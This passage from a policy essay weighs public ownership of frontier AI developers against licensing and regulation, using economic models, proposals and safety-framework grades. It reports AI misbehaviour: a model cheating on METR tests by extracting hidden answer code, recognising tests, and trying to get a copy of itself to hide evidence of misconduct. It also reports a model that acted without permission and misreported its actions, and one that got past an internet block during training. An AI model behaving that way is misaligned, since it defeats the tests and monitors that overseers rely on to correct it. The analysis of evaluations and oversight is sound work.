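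Schneier and Sanders mostly want AI to serve the public and answer to voters. They bring up safety when they discuss the companies' history, because the founders of both companies feared what unrestrained corporate development might lead to. A public laboratory could also limit training runs according to their costs and benefits, instead of matching every move a competitor makes.

As a safety policy, though, their plan would take effect at an awkward time. A developer with plenty of investors would stay private and free to race. One close to bankruptcy has little left to lose from an accident, so the government would have to step in before it failed. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to be "open". If that means publishing the models themselves, a public laboratory could not recall one that proved dangerous. And if free models really are only months behind, a careful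 public laboratory could delay a danger but seldom prevent it.

*The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, also links nationalisation to a financial crash, but its argument is about wealth. It argues that the public should own AI because it comes from humanity's collective work, and that taxpayers should receive the companies if they rescue the industry.

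In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman also reports the suspicion that such forecasts are meant to impress investors. People outside the companies cannot tell whether the staff are building a machine that could kill everyone or committing fraud, and he thinks the public should take control in either case.

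Ackerman is less convincing when he describes a draft bill that Anthropic supports as permission to kill up to 50 people. Under the bill, regulators would block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A threshold for blocking models does not make smaller harms lawful, and developers could still face lawsuits and other rules for them.

Ackerman (2026) wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* after readers mistook his column for a call to bail out the AI industry. He argued that the owners should get nothing, called this a question of sovereignty, and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. His earlier Forever Wars article, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, argued that only the state has enough power to match the AI billionaires.

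The Act is poorly suited to taking ownership. It lets the president put government orders ahead of others, but its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Ackerman would therefore probably need a new law. The Act also poses a safety risk, because officials could use it to weaken a developer's limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to do so in 2026 if Anthropic did not accept his terms, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*.

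None of these writers makes safety the main purpose of ownership, though Ackerman comes closest. In the running example, the owner's purpose would affect the decision to release the model or wait. A project that exists to beat China might release it if Chinese developers were close behind. An owner who mainly wants dividends would consider the $2 billion that waiting costs. Schneier and Sanders' laboratory would be the most likely to wait, since it would have no shareholders to satisfy.

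### A Senate bill that mentions nationalisation

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, raised nationalisation on safety grounds in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Nobody could deploy such a model without taking part, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

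The bill would require the programme, among other tasks, to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence fairly broadly, as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and possibly modify itself in ways that escape human control.

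The bill would not nationalise any company. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and Congress would decide the next step. This order is sensible because officials would learn how the models work before anyone decided whether to take over the companies.

In the running example, however, the bill would not delay the release. It bans developers from deploying a model if they refuse to take part in the tests, but those who take part may deploy a model even if it does badly. The chief executive could release the model the day after reading the department's worrying report. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

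### How much control each proposal would transfer

Most proposals in Washington for public stakes in AI aim to share the profits. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) traces the plan for a stake in OpenAI to Altman, who first pitched it to the administration in early 2025. OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", which it described in a policy proposal in April 2026. Anthropic was not in talks about anything similar. The reported stake of 5% would be worth about $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought in the autumn. Yet if OpenAI were the developer in the running example, the treasury would bear only $100 million of the cost of waiting, and the chief executive would still decide whether to wait.

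Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that governments take small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public computing power, energy support or defence contracts. The returns could pay for public computing or retraining workers. India's government might reportedly take a small stake in the company Sarvam AI on this basis. Kalash thinks such stakes could also help unpopular companies win public trust. But this trust could make the companies less safe if people relaxed because the government had a stake, even though it had no say in the companies' tests.

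The terms of a stake matter more than its size. In October 2026 Trump announced that taxpayers would get 40% of a new shipyard that the defence company Anduril is building in Maryland. Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, found no published terms, so nobody outside the deal could tell whether the 40% came with any control. The terms of the government's 10% stake in Intel are public, and they give officials almost no control.

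Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 such deals worth about $30 billion. The Intel shares reached a market value of $61 billion before falling to roughly $41 billion. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mint that there were "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". If nobody manages the portfolio as an investment, it is unlikely that anyone is using it to supervise safety.

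Senator Sanders's bill would transfer much more control. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly sales, and if a company has other businesses, the public would own half of only the AI business. The idea came from the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed in December 2025 that companies pay a tax in shares. They left the rate to politicians, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*, but thought it should be high enough to give the public an adequate voice in decisions about AI's harms and to compensate injured workers and creators, without driving away much private investment.

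Sanders makes two arguments for public ownership, one about wealth and one about control. The wealth argument is that developers trained their models on everybody's books, songs and conversations. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) answers that "influence does not create ownership", since every inventor uses earlier work. This is a fair objection to Sanders's claim on the profits, but the safety argument does not depend on who contributed to AI, because an accident could also kill people whose writing was never used in training.

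Sanders's equal split of board seats would let the public directors block a release on their own only if releases need the board's approval. A tie would then stop the release, and the public directors could get their three months of testing. If the chief executive can release models without asking the board, stopping one takes a majority, so a tie lets it go ahead. Sanders could give the public directors the power to block major releases by requiring a board vote on each one.

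The public directors would also need the right instructions. The shares would belong to a fund that pays dividends and supports education, health care and housing. Waiting would cost that fund $1 billion, half of the $2 billion total, while its share of the company's expected loss from a disaster would be only $0.25 billion. A commission would therefore vote to release if it considered only the fund's returns, but to wait if it counted the $10 billion of expected harm to everybody. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the commission would manage the fund in the public interest. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them.

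| Proposal | State's share | What the state could decide | Who decides whether to wait three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported OpenAI offer | 5%, as a gift | Almost nothing, unless the terms add a veto | The chief executive |
| Intel's terms, applied to an AI developer | About 10%, for cash | Almost nothing, since the state agrees to vote with the board on most matters | The chief executive |
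| Sanders's bill | 50%, as a tax | Anything that needs a board vote can be blocked | The board if releases need its approval, otherwise the chief executive |
| Full takeover | 100% | Whatever no law or contract settles | A minister, or a manager whom ministers appoint |

### Why part-ownership can beat both extremes

Economists were long sceptical of shared ownership because it usually does badly in the standard theory of incomplete contracts, where each owner can hold up the other and so both put less effort into the business. Schmitz found an exception for public services. Full public ownership can leave a manager with no reason to improve quality, while full private ownership gives the manager too much reason to cut costs. Selling part of a state firm can reduce both problems, so partial public ownership may work better than either.

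The earlier cost-cutting example can illustrate this, though the simplification here is not Schmitz's. Suppose the state takes 20% of the private owner's profits but gets no votes, and the owner still bears the whole cost of any effort. The owner then keeps 80 cents of each dollar saved, so it has less reason to look for harmful savings. It also has less reason to improve quality, because the state takes 20% of that gain too. The table includes another kind of partial control, in which the owner keeps all the profits but the state has to approve every cost cut.

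| Arrangement | 50 cents of damage per dollar saved | 90 cents of damage per dollar saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private | $75m | −$5m |
| State takes 20% of profits, no votes | $80m | $16m |
| State takes 50% of profits, no votes | $69m | $29m |
| State must approve cost cuts, takes no profits | $94m | $76m |
| Fully public, manager easy to replace (λ = 0.5) | $55m | $44m |
| Fully public, manager irreplaceable (λ = 1) | $94m | $76m |

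When the damage is 50 cents per dollar, a 20% public share does better than both full private ownership and full public ownership with a replaceable manager. A 50% share does worse than 20% because it leaves the owner too little reason to improve anything. When the damage is 90 cents per dollar, both shares do better than full private ownership but worse than even the weaker form of full public ownership.

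The approval right does as well as public ownership at its best. The state refuses any cost cut that would do more damage than it saves, and the owner, whom nobody can dismiss, keeps a strong interest in new ideas. A government may therefore gain more safety from a well-chosen veto than from a large block of shares. But this result depends on officials seeing every cut and knowing what damage it would do. If a developer can shorten its tests without telling anyone, a veto over cost cuts is much less useful.

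### A partnership between governments and companies

Governments could also share ownership of the project with each other. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies build and run the largest AI systems together. The partners might include Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and the big cloud companies. They would start with a pilot project, raise their investment in stages and eventually bring in the remaining private projects.

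Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the American company Lockheed Martin builds for several allied governments. The countries that pay more get more of the technology and earlier deliveries. If past trends continue, he expects a single training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and the computers it runs on to cost about ten times as much. Splitting these costs among several governments would make them easier to afford. Companies would contribute money and staff, so taxpayers would not have to pay for everything. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

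He ranked a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private companies | One national government | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

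These are Belfield's judgements rather than measurements, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it. He thinks companies do worst on safety because they do not have to bear the harm they do to others. He thinks a national government does better on safety and security but worse on racing, peace and misuse, because rival countries may feel threatened and one government would hold a great deal of power. Supporters of a national takeover for safety's sake therefore have to explain why greater caution inside the developer would outweigh the extra danger outside it.

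In the running example, the partnership would have no competitor within the alliance to take its customers during the three months of testing, which removes part of the cost of waiting. Several governments could also object to a release. If five partners each had a veto and a 50% chance of objecting to the doubtful model, and they decided independently, there is about a 97% chance that at least one would object. But if each partner also wrongly objected to 5% of safe models, the group would hold up about 23% of them. That is about two of the nine safe models in the earlier licensing example, where the agency could acceptably hold up as many as four. In practice, allies that depend on American chips and computers might not dare to object.

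Belfield also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. He suggests them as a way to make smuggled chips useless, but partners could use the same technology to enforce their vetoes without a court order.

### Control through many small levers

Some AI policy researchers think a full takeover of companies this large is unlikely in the United States, because it would be slow, expensive and legally difficult, and would risk the country's lead in AI. They expect what they call "soft nationalization", in which officials gradually use one power after another, similar to the path The Cairo Review describes.

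Officials could station inspectors inside the laboratories, as the nuclear regulator does at power plants. They could also require approval for large training runs, choose which customers may use a model, ration computing power or demand a say in who runs the company. The United States took this last step in 2008, when it put the failing mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under a conservator, a public body that took over their directors' powers. Private shareholders kept their shares but no longer controlled the companies.

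Kalash describes the same process in 2026 and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. He counts equity stakes, subsidies, government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes as nationalisation. That definition is so broad that almost every large defence supplier would be partly nationalised. A more useful test is who decides when nothing in writing settles the matter. By that test, American developers were still private in December 2026, although officials decided for a time who could use Fable 5.

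Even one lever can change the outcome of the running example, in which the chief executive expects the company to be $1.5 billion better off if it releases the model at once. If government contracts brought the company more than $1.5 billion in profit, a threat to cancel them would be enough to make it wait. But an official can also make that threat to get a model sooner or with fewer safeguards.

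Piecemeal control also divides responsibility among agencies. The inspector who sees a doubtful test result may work for one department while another controls the contracts, and neither is responsible for the whole decision. A company may also find it hard to tell which official's request it must obey. A state owner is easier to hold responsible, because voters and journalists know which minister to blame. Soft nationalization could leave the state with most of an owner's power but little of the responsibility, which a clear licence would avoid.

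### What a takeover would cost

OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in the autumn of 2026, up from $852 billion in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding*. Buying it at that price would cost seven times the $200 billion research and development portfolio that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages. Anthropic has become harder to buy quietly, because the state would now have to deal with public shareholders as well as a few large investors. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83 and sold 980 million of them, according to Goble's *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty*. That comes to about $81 billion.

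The government would get a company for its money, so the purchase price is not a loss to the country in the way an accident is. The cost depends on what the company earns. If the state borrowed $1.4 trillion at 4%, it would pay $56 billion a year in interest. Holding back one doubtful model like the one in the example is worth $8 billion to society. If the developer earned nothing, the state would have to hold back seven such models a year that a licensing agency would have wrongly allowed, just to cover the interest. If the developer's profits covered the interest, the purchase might cost taxpayers little, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that it will earn those profits.

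Some supporters of public ownership would avoid paying for the companies. Sanders would take the shares as a tax, and Ackerman would pay nothing. France, by contrast, made large payments for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues that Sanders's plan would violate it. Supporters could reply that Congress has the power to tax, but a court would have to decide whether a 50% levy on the shares of a few companies is a tax. Until then, the government could not rely on controlling those companies. Waiting for a crash, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, would be a legal way to lower the price, but the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

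### Whether the staff would stay

Researchers are among a developer's most valuable assets, and the state cannot buy them. A headline in Roytburg (2026), *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan*, put the average Anthropic employee's expected worth after the share sale at over $40 million. Schneier and Sanders would match pay to civil service levels and let dissatisfied employees leave. Goble thinks a government that seizes a company gets the building while the people who know what to do "walk out the door".

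The objection is serious, but people with $40 million can leave under any owner. Some researchers might also prefer a public employer. Ackerman mentions Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. The state could also own the developer and hire a contractor to run it and pay private-sector salaries, as the US government does at its nuclear weapons laboratories.

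A smaller staff would make a state-owned developer slower, which matters less for safety than for progress. Suppose so many testers left that the three months of extra tests took six. If each month of delay still cost the same, waiting would cost $4 billion, below the $10 billion of expected harm. Waiting would remain worthwhile until the tests took 15 months.

The greater danger is that researchers will leave a state-owned developer and build the same systems elsewhere. If the state takes over only one developer, they can join a competitor, which would then get more capable while the public laboratory fell behind. The state would own a careful developer that no longer made the most dangerous models. To prevent this, it would have to take over every serious developer at once or require licences for the private ones, and it still could not control researchers who moved abroad.

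## Can safe conduct be written down and checked?

A government could avoid the costs of a takeover if rules made a private developer behave as safely as a state-owned one. In the economic theory, rules can do this when officials can define safe conduct in advance and prove afterwards whether the developer complied.

Developers' safety work varies widely in how easily it can be written down and checked. Officials can already specify some duties, such as reporting an incident on time, and prove whether a developer has met them. They can specify others, such as keeping a model's hacking ability below a set level, but cannot reliably measure compliance. The rest of the work depends on judgement.

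| Kind of safety work | Examples | What an inspector can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Provable duties | Reporting an incident within 72 hours, encrypting a model's weights, running a named test every six months | Whether the developer did it, from dates, logs and documents |
| Duties that rest on weak measurements | Keeping dangerous abilities below a threshold, making safeguards hard to get round, training a model not to deceive its users | A test score, which may be wrong in either direction |
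| Judgements | How long to investigate an odd result, when to stop a training run, whether a model is ready for release | Who decided and what reasons they wrote down, but seldom whether they were right |

### What inspectors can already prove

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required the company to evaluate its models every three months. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round three days late. Anyone with the files could have proved this without knowing anything about AI. The company said the extra days had produced better evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In its review, it also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. Checking dates would not reveal this fault, which can lead a developer to underestimate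 its model even when it runs the required test on time.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of their safety work developers have put in checkable form. It grades twelve companies' frameworks, which are their published plans for handling catastrophic risks. The researchers, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

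Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18% and the lowest score, Cohere's, was 8%. A company that copied each of the group's best practices would have scored 54%, so companies seem to be choosing much of the vagueness. It would have scored 75% on governance, which covers matters such as who decides and who audits, but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have neglected existing governance methods, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. A legislature could require the governance methods now, but any missing risk analysis methods would have to be developed first.

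The best score for measures against model theft was 74%, and Amazon named its encryption standards. The best score for safeguards against misuse was 40%, and no company set a numerical standard for those safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

The grades are based on companies' documents, which may not match their conduct. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised, and a company with poor paperwork may be careful in practice. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and some scores depend on the graders' opinion. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, the company that came third. The study is therefore good evidence that developers have made few verifiable commitments, but much weaker evidence of how safe they are.

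California fines a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so vague wording also makes the law harder to enforce. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February 2025 framework with its August 2025 version and found "may" in several places where the company had written "would". A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise that it "may" do something. Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version referred only to substantial acceleration over historical rates.

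### Three readings for one model

Even an exact threshold is useful only if somebody can tell which side of it a model is on. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

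| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR had given a single estimate of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

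Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but not under the other two. Legislators could settle the matter and make the score provable by writing the standard method into the law. But that method counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheated more would look less capable, and the developer of a powerful, dishonest model might face fewer duties than the developer of an honest one. Counting cheating as success would make a model that had merely found a bug in the test appear able to do weeks of work.

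METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The lowest reading fits that view, since it put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR's judgment is a sensible expert opinion, but a regulator that fined a company based on it would have a hard time defending the fine in court.

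Developers have the same difficulty with biology and hacking. In explaining its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level on its scale, in the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By early September it had rated the model "critical".

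In both cases the company responded to doubt by adding protections. A government could make this a rule by requiring the stricter safeguards unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. An official would still have to decide whether the developer's evidence was good enough.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misconduct.

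METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Both views seem reasonable, but together they make it hard to base a rule on a fixed test, because beyond some point better results may no longer count in a developer's favour.

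An example with invented numbers shows how much less informative a safety test can become when models recognise it. Suppose that one model in ten has a harmful tendency, that a test detects it nine times out of ten, and that harmless models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being harmful. If harmful models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, that chance rises to about 6%. If they always recognise it, the chance is still 10% after a pass, so the regulator has learned nothing from the test. The developer could truthfully report a pass in all three cases.

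METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's report. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### A pledge that its author could revise

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

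Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than expected, so it was often unsure whether a model had crossed one. Governments had been slow to act. The strongest safeguards might also be beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". According to Semafor, an executive also told TIME that one-sided promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

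In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay very capable models in some circumstances. It will do so if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, though this promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe, it will wait until its protections match theirs. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition holds. Its other safety goals are public targets, which it grades itself on and does not treat as firm commitments.

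Anthropic's chief executive and a senior safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps to oversee the company. The same safety officer decides how to interpret the policy. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed the procedures, but not whether the procedures made the models safe. By the end of May Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. One revision gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers, so not all the changes have reduced the checks.

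Anthropic explained the rewrite publicly and at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at other companies. It wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful developers went ahead. But a pledge to pause is meant for that situation, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge when the situation began to look likely. California's law probably did not prevent the change, because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document.

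Congress could have prevented the change by putting the pledge into law. Officials would then have had to use the same inconclusive tests to decide when a model crossed the thresholds. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling its thresholds ambiguous, but METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is independent evidence that the difficulty is real.

### A judgement that no law required

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, and it did not always report its actions accurately.

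Despite these faults, the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to choose between persistence and caution, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Jain also said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original news report did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Outsiders therefore could not check what safety standard OpenAI had set or how far the model fell below it.

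No law in force appears to have required the decision, and Jain gave OpenAI's own standards as the reason for it. In the United States, OpenAI risked at most a fine for breaking its own published plan. The EU's AI Act required it to reduce serious risks, but let the company judge before release whether it had reduced them enough.

Legislators could write a rule that would have stopped this model, such as a ban on releasing any model that does worse than its predecessor on a safety test. Violations would be easy to prove. But the rule would also block a model that did much better on twenty tests and slightly worse on two, and it would give developers a reason to run fewer tests.

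The shelving shows that a private developer can make a costly decision in favour of safety without being ordered to. But it is only one case, and OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. OpenAI itself set the standard for release and decided that the model met it.

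Other judgements have to be made in minutes. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got round a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A rule could require developers to stop a run within 30 minutes of any alarm, and compliance could be checked in the logs. But if most alarms are false, staff would keep interrupting expensive runs unnecessarily, and they might make the monitoring less sensitive to avoid this.

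### What unprovable judgements cost

The earlier cost-cutting example gives a rough idea of how much these gaps matter. When each dollar saved caused 90 cents of damage, an unregulated private developer made a loss of $5 million, while a public one made a surplus of $44 million or $76 million, depending on how easily ministers could replace its manager.

Suppose the developer's possible cost cuts are spread equally over provable duties, weakly measured duties and judgements. Fines charge the owner for all the damage from cuts to provable duties, half the damage from cuts to weakly measured ones, and nothing for poor judgement. The private developer then produces a surplus of $42 million, slightly less than the weaker public developer. Fines for half the damage in all three areas would have the same average but produce a surplus of $56 million. The uneven fines do worse because the owner cuts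 as deeply into judgement as if there were no law.

Even if better tests let the government charge for all the damage in the weakly measured area too, the surplus would rise only to $49 million. Although these figures depend on invented numbers and on the equal split, they suggest that a government which improves its tests but ignores judgement will leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Asking for an argument instead of a test

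A regulator can require the developer to explain its judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for AI usually argue that the model cannot do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. The developer has to find and address the weaknesses in its own argument, so the regulator does not have to foresee every danger or choose the tests.

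Anthropic's earlier policies listed specific controls for each level of danger, an approach it now considers too rigid. It recommends instead that developers of very capable models make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. It also thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must do this and whether their arguments are adequate.

In the running example, a developer whose model scored close to the danger level could not argue convincingly that it was harmless, so an agency would refuse permission until the three months of testing were complete. Safety cases would also reduce the losses from unprovable judgements. If an agency could use them to hold the owner responsible for half the damage from poor judgement, the surplus in the worked example would rise from $42 million to $62 million, a bigger gain than perfect tests would bring.

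But somebody has to decide whether an argument is good. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a sound risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A developer also chooses which evidence to present, and a skilful writer can make a weak case look strong. Anthropic also says that AI systems may soon do much of the analysis behind these arguments and might manipulate the evidence about themselves.

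There is also little practice to build on. Some frameworks mention safety cases, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep risk within the level it called acceptable.

An agency therefore needs the power to reject an argument it finds unconvincing, even if it cannot prove that the model is dangerous, so safety cases fit a licence better than a system of fines. This power covers only the decisions that developers submit to the agency. A safety case for a training run might have set out in advance who would stop it and after what kind of alarm, but the staff on duty would still have had to decide whether to stop it.

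### An owner needs measures too

A minister in charge of a state-owned OpenAI would have to give its managers instructions. "Be safe" would give them no way of knowing whether they were doing enough, and "keep the time horizon below 40 hours" would be hard to check, given METR's three readings. If the minister judged managers by the number of incidents, the managers would have a reason not to look for any. The Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model leaves this difficulty out by assuming that a public owner can see how much damage each cost cut would do.

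An owner's power to act without proof helps when people inside the developer know something they could not prove in court. The staff who tested GPT-6.1 Astra probably knew more about its faults than anyone could learn from two test scores, and a minister could have acted on their opinion the same day. But this power does not help when nobody knows the answer. Under public ownership, METR still would not have known which of its three numbers was right, and Anthropic still would not have known whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon.

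Ownership adds little when compliance with a duty can be proved. When compliance can be measured only weakly, the state as owner would know as little as the developer. Ownership's advantage is in matters of judgement, but even there a minister would probably do what a good agency does, asking managers for their reasons and deciding whether to believe them. The minister could replace a manager whose reasons were poor, while the agency could refuse a licence until the company gave better ones. The minister would have a larger advantage in decisions that never reach an agency, like the one on 20 September, but only if the managers judge such things well.

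### Evidence that would settle the point

Researchers could test whether outsiders are able to judge a developer's safety by giving the same twenty safety cases to several review teams working separately, then comparing which models each team would hold back. The grading by Stelling and colleagues does not test this, because the reviewers discussed their scores until few disagreements were left. Close agreement between separate teams would suggest that an agency could apply a predictable standard, and that a licence could do most of what ownership does. If the teams disagreed widely, the decision to hold back a model would depend on which team reviewed it.

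Agreement between the teams would not be enough, since they might all make the same mistake. Researchers would also need to compare the teams' verdicts with what the models did after release. That would take years, because developers release few models and serious incidents are rare.

In a quicker experiment, OpenAI could give reviewers its internal results for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released, without saying which was which. If most reviewers chose to hold back the same model as OpenAI did, outsiders could have made that judgement from the written record. If they could not tell the two apart, either OpenAI's standard was arbitrary or its staff knew something that the record did not contain. Only the second explanation would favour ownership over regulation, and reviewers could test it by interviewing the staff and then choosing again.

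## What a regulator cannot see, and whether an owner sees more

OpenAI's staff may have known things about GPT-6.1 Astra that no outsider could have learned from the written record. A regulator usually knows less than the company it supervises, and economists have worked out the losses this causes. They began with the regulator's ignorance of how much a company has to spend to do what the government wants, which is a simpler problem than its ignorance of danger.

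### A developer that overstates its costs

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, asked how a government should regulate a firm when only the firm knows its costs. The firm reports a cost, and the government uses the report to set the firm's price and subsidy. The firm will exaggerate its cost unless the government sets terms that let it earn at least as much by reporting truthfully. Economists use the term "information rent" for the gain a firm keeps because the government does not know its costs.

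A hypothetical example shows how large the rent can be. Suppose the government pays a developer for y units of safety work, such as extra testing. The work is worth 10y − y²/2 to the public, so each further unit adds less than the one before. A unit costs the developer either 2 or 4, with equal chance, and only the developer knows which.

A government that knew the cost would buy work until the value of the last unit, 10 − y, equaled its cost. It would buy 8 units from a cheap developer and 6 from an expensive one, and pay only the cost. The public would gain 32 in the first case and 18 in the second, or 25 on average.

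A government that believed whatever cost the developer reported would do much worse. A low-cost developer would claim a cost of 4 per unit, deliver 6 units for 24, spend 12 and keep the other 12. The public would gain 18 whether the developer's costs were low or high.

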